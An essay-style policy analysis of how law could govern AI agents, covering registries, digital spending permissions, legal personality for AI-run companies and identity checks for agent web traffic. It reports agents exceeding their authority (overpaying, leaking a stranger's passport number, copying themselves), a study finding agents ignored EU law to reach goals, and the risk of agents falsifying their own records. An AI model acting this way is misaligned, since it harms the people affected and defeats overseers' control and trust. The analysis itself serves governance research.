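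### What agent-specific rules would add

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes to fill that gap with a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent registry would tie each agent to an identified person or company. Each agent would have permissions and contracts attached to it as software, and a program would check its actions against them as it worked, taking account of the statutes and court decisions then in force. The proposal combines most of the ideas put forward for agents, which are easier to judge one at a time.

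**Identity and registration.** A registry of AI agents would let someone whose passport number leaked find out whose agent had taken it. But criminals would not register, and an agent that works inside its user's browser can pass for a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* responds that organizations should admit only registered agents. This might work for banks and airlines, which already check who their customers are. But Amazon also blocks agents that compete with its own, so a registry would need a further rule on when a site may turn away a registered agent. Privacy is a smaller obstacle, because a registry could work like car license plates, which let the police find a car's owner without revealing the owner's identity to other drivers.

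The AI Act requires automatic logs only from high-risk systems, so an agent that buys plane tickets does not have to keep any. A full log of an agent's work would also be a detailed record of its user's life, held by a company that might be sued. A narrower rule could require the agent to log only what it does to other people's systems, such as signing in, paying or sending a message. This would avoid most of these problems, and the records kept by those systems would provide a check. The log would still not explain why the agent acted.

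**Limits on authority.** The airline never saw the traveler's $400 limit. If the agent had carried a digital permission stating that limit, the airline's computer could have rejected the $700 payment. If the airline had taken the money anyway, it could hardly have claimed it believed the agent had authority. The agent could also pass the permission to a second agent, with the same limit or a lower one. People may set very high limits to avoid interruptions, but even a careless limit of $1,000 caps the loss at $1,000. The larger difficulty is persuading sellers to read the permissions.

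**A duty to obey the law.** The Institute for Law & AI wants agents to have legal duties of their own, and some evidence suggests that agents do not reliably obey the law by themselves. Euronews' *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (2026) reports that the Dutch nonprofit Aithos tested 12 popular models on scenarios involving provisions of the AI Act and EU data protection law, and found agents that ignored the law to reach their goals. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in real use.

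One objection is that strict obedience to the law can be foolish, as it would be for a driver stuck behind a broken-down truck. Germany deals with this problem for driverless cars by requiring a human supervisor. That could work for agents too, if the duty to obey the law were absolute only for serious offenses. Mistakes of fact are harder to deal with. A duty to obey hacking law would not stop an agent that believes its target is a simulation. The agent would also need a duty to check whether the target is real, which is much harder to define and test.

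**Law in machine-readable form.** Some rules translate easily into code, but a standard like "reasonable care" does not. To apply the American rule on canceled flights, for example, a program needs only the time since booking and the number of days until departure. Translators also have to settle questions that the legislature left open, and every agent using the translation would repeat any mistake in it. *Law at the Speed of AI* would pair coded clauses with ordinary legal text and leave the courts' general liability rules in place. The paper lists drafting among the system's limits, and nobody has yet tested the whole design in practice.

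The paper goes too far in claiming that legal and economic systems need infrastructure of this kind to keep functioning once machines take part in them. A Canadian tribunal needed none of it to hold Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. The claim is more plausible when disputes are small and very numerous. A traveler will rarely sue over $300, and no court could hear a million such cases, but a payment system could block a million overcharges before anyone lost money. The rules most worth translating into code first are therefore numerical ones, such as spending limits, refund deadlines and fare caps, where mistakes in the code are also easiest to find.

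## Do the lessons from ships, aircraft, cars and markets carry over to software agents?

When robotaxis reached San Francisco, California already had license plates, traffic police and a Department of Motor Vehicles, so lawmakers mostly had to decide where the machine, or the company behind it, fit in that system. Similarly, a cargo ship had a flag and a master, an airplane had a certified pilot, and a trading program sent its orders through a broker. Each field had licensed operators, registered vehicles or accounts, a dedicated regulator, and a bounded space that someone could order a machine to leave. These systems never covered everyone, since a child crossing the road needs no license, but whoever brought the dangerous equipment was usually licensed or registered.

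The AI agent that paid $700 for a ticket to Denver had few of these things. Anyone may run such an agent without a license. The traveler had accounts with the airline and her bank, but neither company recorded that software was using them. Responsibility for supervising the agent was split among hacking prosecutors, payment regulators and consumer protection officials. Each website can block an agent, as Amazon did with Meta's assistant, but nobody can order an agent off the web the way California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads in 2023.

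Software agents also do less physical harm, and Perlo and colleagues note that purely virtual AI causes none directly. A license matters less for a shopping agent than for a ship's master, because the traveler may be able to cancel her ticket within 24 hours, while a collision at sea can't be undone. But the airline can't take back the stranger's passport number once it has leaked.

### Machines that are hard to see and count

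A pedestrian can see that a robotaxi has no driver, but an airline can't see whether a traveler or a software agent is using its website. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had grown by over 1,700% (cited in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026).

Financial markets work even though someone who buys shares on an electronic exchange usually doesn't know whether a person or a program sold them. The seller's broker knows whose order it was, and European firms must mark orders generated by an algorithm. People can safely deal with programs without knowing it if an intermediary knows who is responsible, but on most of the open web no intermediary has that information.

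Agents are harder to trace than ships because a user can copy an agent in seconds, while a shipowner has to build or buy another ship. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* adds that agents have no lasting body, and that a single conversation can move between data centers mid-sentence.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an agent improve a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in cheap open-source agents to help. Three months later, the FBI asks why the house has been using a defense contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy that approved the connection.

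Exchanges avoid this difficulty because they don't need to count programs. When messages in one interest rate contract rose tenfold in 2019, the exchange could penalize the firms that sent them, no matter how many programs each firm ran. A rule for online agents could treat every copy as belonging to the account that launched it. Hadfield and colleagues also want a record that links each agent to the agent it came from and works whether agents last 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

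### Many laws, one model

Within a few minutes, the traveler's agent did things covered by hacking, contract, payment and privacy law. The Regulatory Review says agents strain the law on injuries, consumer protection and delegation at the same time. Ships also come under many laws, but a flag government issues certificates for the whole ship. An autonomous ship also has a defined operational envelope, which a general-purpose agent lacks.

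Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest something like occupational licensing, which would require special training for agents that work in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure. This would suit an agent that stays in one field. But the traveler's agent went from shopping to intruding on someone's privacy by changing a booking number, and a license would not have prevented this unless software also blocked the request.

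Agents that run on the same model can also make the same mistake, and Hadfield and Koh point out that such errors don't cancel out across the economy. Suppose human assistants book 10,000 tickets a day and each booking has a one in 1,000 chance of an overpayment. About 10 travelers overpay each day. Now suppose the bookings are made by agents that all use one model, which misreads a page layout that appears one day in 1,000. The long-run average is the same, but nobody overpays on most days and all 10,000 travelers overpay on the day the layout appears. At $300 each, they lose $3 million that day.

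The older fields have the same problem, as when two Amazon drones struck the same crane. Stock exchanges responded with price bands, which stop everyone's trades regardless of who caused the trouble. A payment network could similarly pause an unusual burst of purchases, but there is no equivalent for agents sending messages or opening files.

The remaining difference is speed. IMO adopted its code for autonomous ships in 2026 and plans to make it binding in 2032. Hadfield and colleagues write that the speed at which agents learn certain skills has been doubling every three months. Even if that is true of only a few skills, agents in 2032 will probably do jobs that nobody drafting a treaty today would think to cover. Private intermediaries such as exchanges and card networks can move faster because they can change their terms without a treaty, but they write those terms partly to suit themselves.

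### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The comparison works best for agents in trading and payments, and worst for general-purpose agents that individuals run on open models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computer.

| What the older fields had | Agent trading through a broker | Shopping agent from a large company | Agent an individual runs on an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
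| Licensed operator | The broker | None | None |
| Registered vehicle or account | Brokerage account | Customer accounts, usually not marked as used by an agent | Possibly only borrowed or false accounts |
| Dedicated regulator | Securities regulator | Several, each with part of the task | The same ones, if they can find the person |
| Bounded space | The exchange, which can reject orders | Each site controls only its own pages | The same |

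Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well for agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. This is least worrying in trading, where brokers' computers must already check every order. The check works at the agent's speed and doesn't require knowing why the agent placed the order, though a firm can fail to connect it, as Knight Capital did.

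At the other extreme, anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and give it an anonymous account, and no developer can switch that copy off. The shipping code would be of little use because its approvals, audits and logs depend on a company that presents its ship to regulators. Ordinary criminal law still covers the person, as it covers someone who builds an illegal drone at home, but it takes effect after the harm and only if the police can identify that person.

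### Are the companies identifiable enough?

One reply is that most agents are less mysterious than this, because a few well-known companies supply many of them and users typically sign in and pay. Desai and Riedl (2026) think that a server's power to refuse a request may discipline agents better than the law disciplines people. According to Arbel and colleagues, Desai and Riedl would leave responsibility with people and the companies that deploy agents.

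The record partly supports them. When agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, investigators eventually traced them to OpenAI. Amazon easily identified Perplexity as the company to sue. For agents like these, a registry would add little to what subpoenas and company records can already supply.

But knowing the company doesn't establish who should answer for the harm. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers' hidden influence undermines the goals of agency law. The traveler knows which company made her agent but still can't tell why it overpaid. The stranger whose passport number leaked doesn't even know that an agent was involved. Companies can therefore be identified well enough when somebody investigates a large incident, but much less easily when a victim has to trace a small loss alone.

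### What registration could restore

Registration could identify agents as license plates identify cars. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity was an invention. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames to help it tax and conscript people, and companies today must register before they can sue in a state's courts. Agents have no such system. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats registration as part of what lawmakers need before they can write and enforce detailed rules.

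The simplest version would require every agent that makes contracts to have a human or corporate registrant who answers for it. Hadfield and Koh object that the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and a user who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may be unable to foresee or control what it does. This obstacle may be smaller than it looks, since German road law makes a car's keeper pay for injuries regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance spreads the cost. But insurers can price that risk because they have decades of crash data, and nobody has comparable data for agents.

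*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes registering agents in three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier. Standard registration records the agent's attributes and gives its deployer legal protections in return. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists these attributes as the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. For full registration, the deployer also posts a bond that can pay for harm and accepts a set process for resolving disputes. Werbach expects registration to create an insurance market that would sustain the scheme without a government mandate.

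Careful businesses might well join a voluntary scheme, but someone running an untraceable agent on an open model has no reason to. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption will be insufficient and would impose mandates at points that agents need to pass, such as access to American markets and computing power. That would restore some of the boundary that roads and exchanges have, but it would also give cloud companies and banks a policing job.

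Reputation is also harder to attach to software than to a driver. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever, and warn that agents might erase or falsify their own records. An owner could also replace a blacklisted agent with a fresh copy, so the blacklisting would have to apply to the registrant. A permanent record would then punish a small business for one bad piece of software that it may have bought from somebody else.

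### Would legal personality help?

Arbel and colleagues call linking each agent to a human "thin identity" and consider it insufficient, because even a careful owner can't watch every decision. If a Walmart employee killed people, the law would punish the employee and might also hold the store liable. They want the law to be able to deter the agent as well, which requires "thick identity", meaning a stable unit with consistent goals that a penalty can target.

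They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Each act would need a digital certificate unique to the corporation, so a copy of an agent could not bind the corporation without one. Whatever their goals, the agents would need money and computing power, which a court could take away. The managing agents would therefore be careful about whom they trusted with the certificate, and corporations that chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

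The argument depends on agents planning far enough ahead to care about losing their assets. Selection works only after some corporations have failed, possibly at other people's expense. The threat of losing assets also weakens as the money runs out. An A-corp with $10,000 left has little reason to avoid a gamble that might cost somebody else $1 million.

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home, is considering a version of this idea. A draft bill would let an AI agent manage a new kind of entity, the artificial intelligence company, in a 30-month test program. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal form gives victims a defined target for legal claims and that autonomous business will otherwise move offshore. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project, and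 Patibanda-Sanchez is the state official who would chair the committee that admits companies.

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would restore several missing features. Each company would have a registration number, a single owner, a minimum amount of cash and an official who could suspend it. The owner would have to be able to shut the agent down. Before a transaction, the company would have to tell the other party who its owner is, where to complain and when the test ends.

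Those disclosures would not reach everyone. Read literally, the draft allows tests only with other organizations, since its definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. This would protect the traveler by keeping her out of the program. But the stranger would receive no warning, because he never made a transaction with anyone's agent.

The drawback is that the owner is protected from the company's debts. Suppose the state set the minimum at $100,000 and an agent caused $2 million of damage. If the company held only the minimum, victims would recover 5% of their losses, unless they could show that the owner had underfunded the company, committed fraud, willfully broken the law or allowed activities outside its stated purpose. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the law professor Andrew Baker found this protection excessively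 generous. It also notes that company taxes and fees supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, which gives the state a reason to welcome these companies.

The draft's most useful provision presumes that an AI agent intended what it did, along with any consequence that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. That would supply the missing intent when an agent breaks into a database and no human meant it to. The presumption doesn't depend on the agent having legal personality, so lawmakers could apply it in civil claims against whoever runs the agent without creating a new kind of company. Presuming intent in order to convict a person would be much harder to justify.

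Even the most autonomous format in Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" would need a human representative for some acts and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. Experts who spoke to the news agency EFE nevertheless called the plan a laboratory of artificial impunity, ABC Color reported in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial* (2026).

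Hadfield and colleagues doubt that legal personality is necessary, because existing law on injuries, property and corporations can already hold the people behind an agent responsible, and a new legal person might help them escape that responsibility. An ordinary company can own the assets and be sued. Legal personality adds something only when an agent has no human behind it, and such an agent is the least likely to apply for a certificate.

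Delaware's test could produce evidence on these points, but as of November 19 nobody had introduced the bill, and many of the program's records would be exempt from public disclosure (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Outsiders would have to rely largely on the state's own account of how the test went.

### Priority for agents that identify themselves

The American drone proposal would give priority to pilots who broadcast their position. Websites could similarly give agents that identify themselves priority over other visitors.

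Suppose an airline opens a sale and its server can handle 1,000 requests a minute, but 1,200 arrive. Identified agents send 600, agents that hide what they are send 300, and people send 300. If the server picks at random, one request in six has to wait, including about 50 from people. If it serves identified agents first, only 400 places remain for the other 600 requests, so one in three of those has to wait, including about 100 from people.

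The people's chance of waiting has doubled, though they have done nothing differently, because the server can't distinguish them from the hidden agents. They are in the position of the crop duster without a transmitter. The airline could put people first instead, but then visitors would have to prove they were human by solving a puzzle or showing an ID. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this kind of friction. It would be worst for people whose browsers look unusual, perhaps because they use a screen reader or block tracking.

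A better design would vary the check with what the visitor wants to do. Hadfield and colleagues note that people need an ID to open a bank account but not to pay cash. In their plan, an agent would carry an identifier, like a license plate, that a registry could trace. The airline could let anyone read fares, ask an agent for its identifier when it buys a ticket, and require proof of authority before it opens an existing booking. The last check would have protected the stranger's passport number. People would notice little change, since they already sign in or pay at those points.

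Most of the burden would then fall on developers and websites. A registration fee that is trivial for a large company might deter a student running an open model, and a small hotel might not know how to check an identifier, so low fees and easy-to-use software would matter as much as the rule itself. Failures would be easier to handle than in aviation, because a pilot may not know that a transmitter has stopped working, whereas a server that rejects an agent's identifier can notify the agent immediately.

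The weak point is that a pilot's priority would come from federal law, while an online agent's would come from the site's owner, who could withdraw it or use the identifier to shut out a competitor. Perplexity did not identify its agent to Amazon, which had already told Perplexity to stay away. Developers will have little incentive to identify their agents unless large sites must give a legitimate reason for refusing them. The proposed US AI AGENT Act would direct NIST to identify technical standards for authentication between agents and online platforms. Such standards could settle how an agent proves who is behind it, but a site could still refuse the agent after learning this.
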